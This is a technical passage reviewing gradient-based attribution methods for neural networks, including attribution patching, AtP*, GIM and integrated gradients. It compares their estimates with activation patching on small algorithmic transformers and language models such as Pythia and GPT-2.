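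### Inside the 432-parameter network

Two of the trained units together track the largest number so far, rather than holding clean leave-one-out maxima. One stores the previous maximum, and the other stores any excess of the latest number over it. When the network reads the 3 after the 5, the excess is ReLU(3 − 5) = 0, and its derivative is also 0.

Three other units that ARC decoded store a maximum minus the latest number. After the network has read 5, 3 and 1, one of these units holds max(3, 1) − 1 = 2. Its derivative with respect to the third number is −1, and the unit reaches zero when that number rises to 3, where the ranking changes. The gradient therefore reflects the comparison, but only for one step. When a fourth number arrives, these units subtract it instead, and the third number's derivative becomes zero in all five units.

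The other 11 units could still give numbers smaller than the top two a gradient in the logits. Most of these units have dense connections, and ARC could not fully explain them. Martin Keane, who took up ARC's challenge in the comments on the post, provides indirect evidence that the smaller numbers do affect the logits. When he set every number except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, so the smaller numbers must sometimes cause errors in the original network. Their gradients at least partly reflect this interference rather than how close a number is to becoming the second-largest.

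Keane also recorded which units were active at each step. When the set of active units is fixed, each step is a matrix multiplication, and the steps after the second of the two large numbers combine into a single matrix. The set was fairly stable after the network had read a large number, and changing the two numbers seldom switched a unit on or off. A gradient should therefore predict the logits well for these simplified lists, even for sizeable changes to the two numbers.

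Such a gradient leaves out how the pattern came about. Keane found a different combined matrix for every pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy, and the matrix also depends on which of the two comes first. When the largest number comes first, the matrices' largest eigenvalues have sizes between 0.76 and 1.05, so they roughly preserve or shrink a signal. In the reverse order, the sizes are between 1.37 and 2.91. A gradient with respect to the numbers holds the matrix fixed, much as frozen attention holds the attention weights fixed. These are informal notes on one network, and Keane describes them as incomplete.

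The jump in the final answer also hinders training. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a thesis written mostly at ARC, notes that a small recurrent network's top answer on a given list is piecewise constant in its weights, so gradient ascent on the number of correct answers is impossible. Wu instead estimates accuracy over the whole input distribution directly from the weights. This estimate has a usable gradient, and optimising it raised accuracy beyond what training with the standard cross-entropy loss had achieved.

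### Reversing and sorting

Reversing a list and sorting it both require a network to move numbers to new positions. In reversal, where a number goes depends only on its position in the list, so the last input is always the first output. In sorting, it depends on how the number compares with the others. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained transformers of the same design on each task and asked whether gradients identify the parts of the network that matter.

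Each transformer has four layers of four attention heads and one MLP (the block that processes each position separately), making 20 parts. Ye trained the transformers on lists of three to seven integers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. For each transformer, Ye looked for a length at which it got between 20% and 75% of lists right, so that damage would show up in the accuracy. Ten transformers learned sorting and nine learned reversal, each from different random starting weights.

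A part's gradient score is the average size of the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights, adjusted for how many weights it has. For attention heads, Ye included only the value and output weights. Ye measured a part's effect as the drop in accuracy when its output is replaced by that output's average. Ye ranked the 20 parts by score and by effect and compared the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

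| | Reversal | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Range across networks | 0.59 to 0.82 | −0.18 to 0.64 |
| Average when zeros replace the outputs | 0.73 | 0.34 |

The gradients did well on the purely positional task in all nine networks, so a gradient ranking of a network's parts can work even when the network routes by position. On sorting, the result depended heavily on the random starting weights. Ye also reports a correlation of −0.445 from a preliminary check with activation patching on one network.

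Ye calls parts that rank much higher by effect than by gradient "hidden heroes", and parts with the opposite mismatch "gradient bloats". Among the attention heads of the sorting networks, 17 of the 31 heroes were in the last layer and 21 of the 35 bloats were in the second. The average gradient was 3.3 times as large in the second layer as in the last, so depth may explain much of the mismatch. Comparing parts only with others in the same layer would help to settle this, but Ye doesn't report doing so.

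Removing two heroes at once from a reversal network lowered accuracy by 36.4 points on average, compared with 10.1 for two bloats. This comparison is partly circular, because Ye used the measured effects to assign parts to the two groups. On sorting, removing two bloats lowered accuracy more than removing two heroes (25.4 points compared with 13.9), though results varied widely between networks.

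Ye's explanation is redundancy. Removing the sorting networks' bloats one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points each, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points, about 14 times as much. In two of the ten networks, the joint removal reduced accuracy to zero. It is fairer to compare the joint loss with the sum of the single losses. That sum is about 6 points if Ye removed two parts, or about 11 if Ye removed every attention head that met the threshold (about 3.5 per network). The joint loss is still four to seven times the sum.

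Given this redundancy, the gradient ranking looks better than the low correlation suggests. The bloats ranked high by gradient, and they turned out to be essential as a group. Removing one part at a time didn't reveal this because the others compensated. The cancellation that redundancy causes in attention scores doesn't affect value and output weights, so redundant parts can all have large gradients.

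Redundancy doesn't explain the heroes, the study's false negatives, which have small gradients but large effects even when removed alone. Selection could be one cause, but Ye's measurements can't show this because Ye left out the query and key weights to keep routing from confounding the scores. Replacing a head's output also removes the results of its routing. The ablation ranking therefore includes effects of routing that the gradient ranking leaves out, and this difference could matter more for sorting than for reversal.

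Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, studied a smaller sorting network, a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and no MLP. It reads an unsorted list, then writes it out in order, one number at a time. After writing the 3 from the list 8, 3, 5, it attends mainly to the 5, because its queries and keys favour the smallest number larger than the current one. The values and output weights only copy the number it attends to. A score based only on the values and output weights would therefore miss the comparisons, as with the hand-built sorting network.

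Early in training, that network's two heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers, but later they divided the numbers between them. So sorting doesn't always lead to the overlap that Ye found, at least in a network this small.

### Small gradients after training

A trained network can also have tiny gradients because its predictions are confident and correct. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters on sequences of three kinds of brackets. At each position, the network must output the current symbol, the number of brackets still open and whether the sequence has been valid so far. McCann replaced the output of each of ten parts of the network with its average and compared the change in the loss with the estimate from attribution patching.

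Across five training runs, the correlations between estimate and measurement were −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59. With only ten parts, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, and only the first does, barely. McCann stresses that three of the five are negative, but it is safer to conclude that the estimates were close to useless than that they were reliably backwards.

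McCann attributes the failure to the loss, whose gradient becomes small and noisy near the end of training. A choice between two options shows the size of the problem. If the correct option's logit leads by $m$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L=\log(1+e^{-m})$$

At a lead of 10, the derivative of the loss is −0.000045, as small as for the attention switch with a gap of 10. If removing some part turns that lead into a deficit of 10, the linear estimate of the rise in loss is 0.0009, while the true rise is 10. This error can occur without any selection inside the network. If the metric is the lead itself, the derivative is −1 or 1, depending on the direction of the subtraction, and the estimate at this last step is exact.

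Some metrics have a gradient of zero when the network is unmodified. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* gives the example of the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, in this case the outputs of the modified and original networks. Without a modification, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero too. The paper instead uses task-specific metrics such as score differences. The metric may therefore be the cause of a near-zero attribution score for an internal part, and an analyst can check this by switching to a difference of logits.

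McCann's own data also suggest that routing wasn't the main cause. In the first of the five networks, removing the attention head with the largest effect raised the loss by 23. This head spreads its attention almost evenly over earlier positions to count open brackets, so it hardly selects anything. The estimates from attribution patching still clustered near zero.

IG did far better. With 32 points, its scores correlated with the measured effects at above 0.9995 in every run. McCann notes that this has to happen. The calculation moves a single part from its average to its actual value while the rest of the network responds, so by completeness the score equals the measured effect, apart from numerical error. The agreement shows that 32 points were enough, not that IG revealed how the network works. More would have been needed if the loss along these lines depended on very steep switches like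 those in Hao's bracket network.

This version of IG also doesn't save any computation. It needs 32 gradient calculations for each part, whereas measuring the effect directly takes one modified run. *When Attribution Patching Lies* distinguishes this version from the procedure in EAP-IG, which moves all the parts at once and needs less computation. The guarantee for each separate part doesn't apply to the EAP-IG procedure.

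McCann repeated the comparison on Pythia-70m, a small language model with six layers, and got a correlation of 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for IG. Most of the estimates from attribution patching were 10 to 100 times too small. The test used only this model and eight short passages, with a single score for each layer.

Finishing training doesn't always have this effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* treats attribution patching as accurate in GPT-2 on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, but as failing on the same task in the larger Pythia-410M. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a similar split between two trained models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The estimates correlated with activation patching at 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only at 0.089 in π0.5.

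### From small networks to large ones

A single small network can disprove a general claim. For example, the list (5, 3, 1) shows that a number with no gradient can decide the answer after a realistic change. Small networks also let researchers vary one thing at a time, as Ye did by changing the task and keeping the architecture. But they can't show how often a failure occurs in large models, which differ in training data, redundancy and typical confidence.

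Ye makes the stronger claim that gradient attribution should work best on simple algorithmic tasks, so its failures there give a lower bound on its failures elsewhere. The other results give reasons to doubt this. A network that solves its task almost perfectly has a very small loss gradient, while a language model often has a larger one because it is unsure of the next word. Comparisons with a single right answer may also push a network towards harder selection than ordinary text does. Failures could therefore be either more or less common in larger models.

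Tests on small networks also depend on how researchers define the right answer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested three methods of finding circuits, one of them based on gradients, on two transformers compiled with Tracr. All three recovered the known circuit perfectly when the method and the reference circuit used the same kind of replacement for removed activations, but missed part of it when the replacements differed. The choice of replacement affects which connections belong in the circuit, because a connection can carry information that matters under one replacement but not under another.

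The perfect score is also evidence for gradient methods, because compiled transformers use hard attention, which should cause problems for those methods. But the gradient method in that test scored whole parts of the network, not the individual attention scores, whose gradients shrink towards zero when attention saturates.

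## Gradient estimates against interventions in language models

Researchers can't read the correct attributions off a large language model's weights, so they compare gradient estimates with the effects they measure by activation patching. Attribution patching ranks most components well but misses some with large effects. Researchers disagree about whether these errors come mainly from the nonlinearity right after the missed component, such as a saturated softmax, or from the rest of the network.

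### Queries and keys in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison in 2024, on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the clean prompt names Barcelona and leaves its country to be filled in, and the other prompt does the same for Beijing. The metric is the negative log-probability of "Spain". At every token position, they patched each attention head's query, key, value and output separately, then compared each part's rank by measured effect with its rank by attribution patching.

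In Pythia-12B, gradient estimates ranked many components with large effects far too low. Queries and keys stood out among these components, and many of the missed queries and keys changed the attention weights substantially when patched. Softmax saturation would produce this pattern, because a query or key acts only through its own head's softmax, while values and head outputs don't pass through it.

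Their remedy runs the softmax for real and linearises only what comes after it. For a query, this query-key fix has four steps:

1. Run the model on the other prompt and store the query.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store the keys and attention weights $\alpha_k$, and compute the gradient of the metric with respect to each weight.
3. Combine the stored query with the clean keys and recompute the softmax, which gives new weights $\alpha'_k$.
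4. Multiply the change in each weight by its gradient and add up the products:

$$\hat I=\sum_k(\alpha'_k-\alpha_k)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\alpha_k}$$

In the earlier head with values 1 and 0, the score gap goes from 10 to −10, so the first attention weight falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005. The gradient is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, so the estimate is −0.9999. This equals the true change, whereas the plain gradient gave −0.0009. The fix is exact here because a head's output is linear in its attention weights. In a full model, the layers after the head still add some error.

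Correcting keys takes more work than correcting queries, since one key can affect the attention of every later position. Recomputing the attention weights separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, but Kramár and colleagues found a method that takes time proportional to the square. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes, and it removed many of the false negatives in Pythia-12B.

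The fix corrects the estimates for queries and keys but not for the components that produce them, which limits its use for tracing a selection further back. If an MLP in layer 3 matters because it shapes a query in layer 10, the MLP's estimate still comes from a gradient that has passed backwards through layer 10's saturated softmax.

Even without corrections, attribution patching found the most important parts with less computation than any alternative in the study, including patching parts in random order or in random groups. It did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of text, where patching disturbs much more than one clean behaviour. It severely missed only a small minority of parts.

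### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues also found false negatives caused by cancellation rather than saturation. A part can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect, through one later layer, is −0.9, so the true total is 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −1.0, the estimated total is 0, and a modest error on one path removes the part from the ranking.

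Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer to zero. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, the part in this example gets an estimate of 1.0 when GradDrop blocks the later layer and 0 in the other passes, so its score is 1/11, or about 0.09. In a 48-layer model, the score would be about 0.02. The score is therefore no longer zero, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

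In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three worst-missed neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total, so indirect effects had cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused that miss, it must have been between two indirect paths. For attention components, the query-key fix brought most of the improvement. Averaging over many prompts made GradDrop less useful, because the cancellations vary by prompt.

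Kramár and colleagues use the name AtP* for attribution patching with both changes. It can still miss parts, so they also check the low-ranked ones by sampling.

### Averaging along a path

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connection from part $i$ to part $j$ as

$$I_{ij}=(a_i-\tilde a_i)\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_j}$$

where $a_i$ and $\tilde a_i$ are part $i$'s activations on the two prompts, $h_j$ is the input to part $j$ and $z$ is the output. EAP-IG averages this gradient over several points between the two prompts, mixing either their input embeddings or their internal activations. For the switch from a score gap of 10 to −10, five midpoints give an estimate of −1.14 and ten give −0.998, so a single soft switch doesn't need many points.

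Ten points take ten forward and backward passes, however many connections the model has. But all the activations move together, so a connection's score combines its own effect with its interactions with everything else that changed. Moving one head at a time would avoid this but take much more compute. *When Attribution Patching Lies* puts it at 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, or about 25 GPU-days per task.

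In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) apply IG only to the softmax. They want to explain why a head at one token attended to another token, so they attribute a single attention weight. The vector at each position is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the attention score is a sum of their contributions. Each contribution pairs one earlier component with one direction that the head's query-key matrix reads. IG ranks the contributions by their effect on the attention weight. The procedure then removes them in that order, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight drops below a threshold. It repeats this for the heads that supplied the removed contributions, working back towards the input.

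The ranking is an estimate, but the method actually removes the contributions and keeps them removed, so redundancy between two contributions can't mask their effect for long. An earlier version of the method used a linear stand-in for the softmax. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the new version shrank the average graph from 7,086 connections to 215 for Gemma-2 2B, and from 639 to 154 for GPT-2 Small. Some of that reduction comes from a narrower definition of a contribution rather than from the change in how the softmax is handled. The method identifies what made a head attend to a token, not whether that attention mattered for the output. When Franco and colleagues deleted some of the contributions they had found, performance on the name task often changed measurably.

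### Attention self-repair

In the earlier example of self-repair, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, the query-key fix also returns zero for the first score, because the weight changes of −0.5 and +0.5 cancel. Zero is the correct estimate of the effect of patching this one score, but Edin and colleagues argue that this effect is the wrong quantity to estimate. They borrow an example from Judea Pearl in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and both are responsible for his death even though stopping either one alone wouldn't have saved him.

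To find out how common such cases are, they took the most influential 1% of attention weights and looked for sets of two or more positions that each had a weight above 0.01 and nearly the same effect on the output. They found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. In Llama-3.2 1B, deleting the two largest scores together consistently had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

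Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2. This shifts some weight to positions with different values, whose contributions no longer cancel. For weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and the same values as before, the derivative for the first score rises from 0.005 to 0.015. Deleting both of the large scores would lower the output by 0.99, so the derivative is still far too small to serve as a measurement.
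- It treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant. Layer normalisation rescales a position's vector to a standard size before the next block reads it, so removing one part's contribution amplifies all the others. An ordinary gradient includes this compensation.
- It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input. Suppose an input of 3 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15. The score is 180, and setting the input to zero removes all of it. The gradient times the change gives 360, because it counts the input once through the query and once through the key. Edin and colleagues concede that halving is too crude for a part that feeds mainly one of the two.

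GIM was tested on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, which keeps only a model's highest-scoring connections, replaces the signals on all the others with activations from a different prompt, and measures how much of the full model's performance remains. The result is averaged over circuits of different sizes and can exceed 1, because dropping connections that work against the right answer lets the reduced model beat the full one. Over eleven combinations of model and task, random scores averaged 0.27, EAP 0.93, EAP-IG 1.56 and GIM 2.13. On a second measure, which rewards matching the full model rather than beating it, GIM did about as well as EAP-IG.

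It would be natural to credit this lead to the repair of the softmax, but Edin and colleagues' own ablation test points elsewhere. They scored the words of a prompt with one of the three changes switched off at a time. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's prediction falls without the top-scoring words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words remain, so lower is better. These are averages over five models and six datasets:

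| Version of GIM | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softened softmax | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the constant divisor | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without the halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The softened softmax contributes by far the least to GIM's performance. Edin and colleagues expect improvements on words to carry over to circuits, but they didn't run the ablation on circuits. Self-repair is evidently common, but it may explain little of GIM's high scores.

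### A dispute over the source of the error

*When Attribution Patching Lies* argues that most of the error of attribution patching arises in the network downstream of the patched part, and that fixes aimed at the part itself are bound to fall short. It writes the error for a change $\delta$ in a part's activation as

$$E=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the metric's second derivatives with respect to that activation. The paper's main evidence concerns MLP neurons in three model families. It compares the curvature of the metric with respect to a neuron's input $u$ with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, $f''(u)$. The first was 2 to 66 times as large as the second, and the correlation between them was 0.04. A correction based on $f''(u)$ left errors above 750%, worse than no correction at all.

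This comparison doesn't settle where the error comes from. If the neuron's output is $a=f(u)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{du^2}=\frac{dM}{da}\,f''(u)+\frac{d^2M}{da^2}\,f'(u)^2$$

for the metric $M$. The term with $f''(u)$ comes from the neuron's own nonlinearity, and the other comes from the network downstream. But the local term also contains $dM/da$, the metric's sensitivity to the neuron, and the comparison as the paper describes it leaves this factor out. The factor varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron. Even if the downstream term were zero, $f''(u)$ alone would therefore be a poor guide to the curvature and a poor correction.

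Another result in the same paper supports the local explanation. Patching a neuron before its activation function is the same intervention as patching it afterwards, so the measured effect is the same and only the gradient estimate differs. The median error fell from 35.2% for estimates made before the activation function to 4.3% for estimates made after it in Pythia-410M, and from 35.4% to 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B. Leaving the neuron's own nonlinearity out of the linear estimate thus removes most of the error. Kramár and colleagues took their neuron activations after the activation function for this reason, and their query-key fix likewise leaves the softmax out of the linear estimate.

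An attention head's output, by contrast, is added directly to the sum that later layers take as input, so any error has to come from downstream. The paper's results on attention concern head outputs, whereas the false negatives in Pythia-12B were queries and keys. Each explanation fits the components it was tested on.

The paper also directly compares three methods on head outputs in Pythia-410M. AtP* reduced the median error from 4.4% to 2.9%, GIM reduced it to 2.6%, and the paper's own correction reduced it to 1.0%. This is weak evidence about AtP* because the original query-key fix changes only the estimates for queries and keys, and the paper's version of GradDrop suppresses gradients by a different rule from the one Kramár and colleagues published.

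### A second-order correction and a warning score

The paper's correction adds the quadratic term to the usual estimate. It needs only the product $H\delta$, not the whole Hessian, which would be impractical to write out. Automatic differentiation computes this product with one extra backward pass. In practice, the calculation takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. A multi-step version splits the change into $K$ equal steps and applies the correction at each one. If the metric is smooth enough, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

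The same term yields a warning score, which compares the correction with the original estimate $\hat\Delta$:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A warning score near 1 means that curvature could change the estimate by as much as the estimate itself. One example is head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which detects repeated words. Its measured effect on the name task is 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates this effect as 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so an analyst who verified only the top 20 would miss it. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's warning score is (0.404 − 0.174) / 0.174 = 1.32, well above the paper's threshold of 0.3.

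The score is a usable but noisy general test for bad estimates. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. It caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged parts had errors that large. Correcting only the flagged heads can still save computation. On GPT-2's name task, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

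The main test calculates the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of effects across heads. The fact tasks require a factual completion and use a random token to corrupt the prompt.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | IG per head, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
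| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too costly |

The correction removes most of the error on some tasks. On Pythia-410M's name task, a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error, and on the fact tasks, even five steps leave most of the error.

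The error that remains with IG may not come from curvature. By completeness, IG for a single head should approach the patching effect as the number of points grows, yet on Pythia-410M's name task its error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. This suggests that the estimates and the measurements differ in some other way, such as in exactly which activations they change or in numerical precision. The 32% to 64% errors of ten-point IG on the fact tasks may have the same cause.

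For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the paper reports that the single correction takes 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task. These times depend on computing one Hessian product for all heads together and reading off each head's share. That share includes the head's interactions with every other head, which is also the drawback of EAP-IG.

In this test, GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, with an error of 54.7% on GPT-2's name task. However, it leads the other methods at finding circuits. The next table compares the multi-step correction's benchmark scores with those that Edin and colleagues report for the other methods. The two papers' figures for EAP-IG are close enough to make the comparison reasonable.

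| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Gemma-2 2B, names | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Gemma-2 2B, easy science questions | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.94 | 2.36 |

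The reversal makes sense given what each method tries to estimate. Patching one head measures its effect while every other head stays intact, whereas a circuit test removes thousands of connections at once, so redundant parts fail together. The second-order estimate is therefore better for predicting what a single edit will do, and GIM is better for finding a small subnetwork that still does the task.

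### Does the correction cover saturated attention?

The theory behind the correction assumes that the metric has second derivatives everywhere between the two activations, and that their rate of change is bounded. A softmax satisfies this even when it is saturated. But for the switch from a score gap of 10 to −10, the theory only guarantees an error below about 15, which is useless because the output can change by at most 1.

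The switch shows how differently the methods behave when a selection really flips:

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.0009 |
| One second-order correction | −0.010 |
| GIM's softened softmax | −0.07 |
| Five-step correction | −0.86 |
| IG, ten points | −0.998 |
| Query-key fix | −0.9999 |
| True change | −0.9999 |

The warning score does detect the problem. Far out on the flat part of a softmax, the second derivative is almost as large as the first, so the score here is about 10, half the change in the gap. But moving the gap from 10 to 30 also gives a score of 10, although the head only attends slightly more strongly to the position it had already selected. The score does not distinguish this small change from a switch to another position, which may contribute to its many false alarms.

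To check the smoothness assumption on real models, the paper estimated how fast the second derivatives change and compared the resulting bound with the actual error. The bound held for 82% of the tested head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. But the estimate uses only the endpoints and midpoint of each path, so it could miss a narrow switch elsewhere.

An argmax or a top-$k$ step between the patched part and the output breaks the assumption completely. If the patch changes only the scores being compared, the first and second derivatives are zero at every sampled point, so attribution patching, both corrections and IG return zero. The paper sets the warning score to infinity when the estimate is exactly zero, which would flag the part but also every irrelevant part with a zero estimate. The idea behind the query-key fix still works, because recomputing a selection doesn't require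 a derivative.

The paper did test one setting with a hard threshold, using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In GPT-2, estimates from plain attribution patching of single features had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the measured effects. The test patched features after the threshold had been applied, so the change presumably didn't have to cross the threshold. The paper leaves the threshold's effect on the estimates to future work.

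### Holding the attention weights fixed

If real prompts seldom make a head switch, the near-zero gradients of attention scores do little harm. *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026) measures the effect of changes in attention. It copies the whole vector at one position and layer from one run of a model into another and records the change in the output. It then repeats the patch with all later attention weights held at their values from the unpatched run. The second patch cannot change where later heads attend, so it can act only through the content they move.

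Holding the attention weights fixed kept 0.90 of the total effect, summed over the tested locations on up to 78 tasks in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters. Changes in attention therefore accounted for about a tenth of the effect. This suggests that attribution methods that freeze attention, like the common version of layer-wise relevance propagation, would miss little of the effect on such tasks.

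There are two reasons not to generalise from this number. First, the tested locations include the last position after the last layer, which raises the share because no attention follows and fixing the attention weights can't remove anything. More importantly, the two prompts in a pair often share a sentence frame and differ in only a few words. In one pair, a review calls a film "sweet" and says the writer "cherished" it, and its counterpart uses negative words in the same places. The model can answer both by attending to the same positions, so a patch has hardly any routing to change, even if the model would fail without that routing. Pairs that put the answer in different places in the text would be a better test.

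The same study also tested gradients taken halfway between the two activations instead of at the start, which cancels the quadratic error. The median ratio of estimate to measured effect was between 1.01 and 1.03 in each model, and the halfway estimates were more accurate than those from the starting point at 79% to 86% of locations. Such accuracy would be surprising if large switches were common in these experiments, because for the switch from 10 to −10 the halfway gradient gives an estimate of −5, which is five times too large. Each halfway gradient needs its own run, so the method saves no computation compared with patching the location directly.

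### What patching can miss

Patching measures the effect of a difference between two prompts, so a part with the same activation in both scores zero. Kramár and colleagues note that a head's query may have a negligible effect only because the chosen prompts leave it unchanged, which is partly why they patch head outputs. In the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, the heads that find the city's name may use nearly identical queries. Patching and attribution patching would then both score those queries near zero, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the queries don't matter.

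The choice of prompts can also change the results. *Beyond Patching* cites earlier findings that different replacement prompts lead to different circuits for the same task, and that a circuit found with one wording may not hold for a paraphrase. Its own method uses no replacement prompt, and instead computes gradients for several paraphrases and looks for the directions they share. In GPT-2, the method's ten highest-ranked heads on the name task all belonged to the known circuit. But it represents each head only by its value and output weights, so it leaves out the queries and keys that do the routing.

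Patching one location at a time also divides an effect among the locations that share it. In the film review, the adjective and the verb both carry the sentiment, and copying either one alone at an early layer moves the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer. Mixing copied and original activations can also move the answer further than replacing the entire input. In Pythia-410M, copying the adjective and verb positions together at two middle layers produced about 120% of the full-replacement change.

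The overshoot becomes systematic when an experimenter trains the patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which direction of a vector to copy, and its training rewards a larger effect on the output. Copying only the learned direction can therefore change the output more than copying the whole vector. Suppose the difference between two runs is (1, 0) and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole difference changes the output by 1. Copying only its component along a direction 22.5 degrees from the first axis towards the second changes the output by 1.21, because this also changes the second coordinate, which is the same in both runs.

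In the six models, directions learned by DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Much of the extra effect came from changes in attention. A learned direction can raise a head's attention to a position even if the head is insensitive to the real difference between the prompts. At the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole vector produced 0.09 of the effect of changing the full input, and the learned direction produced 0.86. With the later attention weights held fixed, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09.

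The learned patch switched on attention that neither prompt would have produced. A finite change can therefore overstate a part's importance, just as a gradient can understate it. An experimenter who finds a large effect where the gradient is near zero should check whether copying the whole vector from a real prompt has the same effect.

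## Tests of whether attributions account for position

A gradient attribution can leave out what decided an output even when no part of the network is saturated. For example, suppose one model returns the first of two numbers and another returns the smaller. For the input (4, 9), both output 4, and both have derivatives of 1 for the 4 and 0 for the 9. Gradient × input and IG with a zero baseline therefore give scores of 4 and 0 for both models. These scores are correct, but an analyst can't tell from them whether the 4 counted because it was small or because it came first. Swapping the two numbers would show which, since the first model would then output 9 and the second would still output 4.

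Most attribution methods score only the token embeddings, so they have no input to credit for influence that comes from a token's position. The way the model encodes position determines what happens to that influence.

### Position in a sum and in a rotation

In a model that adds position vectors to token embeddings, the first layer receives $z_i=E_i+P_i$, where $E_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $P_i$ is its position vector. The output has the same gradient $g$ with respect to both vectors, so gradient × input for the sum is $g\cdot E_i+g\cdot P_i$. Code that multiplies $g$ by $E_i$ alone omits the position term $g\cdot P_i$, while code that uses $z_i$ includes it in the token's score without labeling it as position.

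IG scores often leave out the effect of position because the baseline keeps the same positions as the input. *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial for the attribution library Captum, explains a BERT model that answers questions by marking a span of text. Its standard baseline replaces the words with padding tokens but keeps their position numbers. By completeness, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real words and its output for padding in the same places, so they don't measure how a different word order would change the output.

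The tutorial also scores word and position vectors separately, using a baseline in which every token has position number 0. For the last word of one answer, "kinds", the word score is 0.49 and the position score is 0.85, each the highest in its list. The code scales the two lists separately, so the higher position score doesn't mean position mattered more. The baseline is also odd, because BERT never saw a text in training with every token in first position. A comment in the code suggests randomly permuting the position numbers instead, which would at least compare one order with another.

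Rotary encoding adds no position vector, so there is no separate position term to keep. An analyst could differentiate with respect to the position number, because the angle of rotation varies smoothly with it, but the derivative would describe shifts of a fraction of a token, which never occur. In the standard design, the fastest-rotating pair of coordinates turns by one radian per token. If a query pair and a key pair have length 1 and line up at distance 0, they contribute $\cos(d)$ to the attention score at distance $d$. The derivative at 0 is 0, yet moving the key three tokens away changes the contribution from 1 to −0.99.

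### Position-aware LRP

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, give position inputs of its own. They redefine the input of a transformer with $K$ layers as a set of token-position pairs:

$$\mathcal S=\{(E_i,(P_{i,1},\dots,P_{i,K}))\}$$

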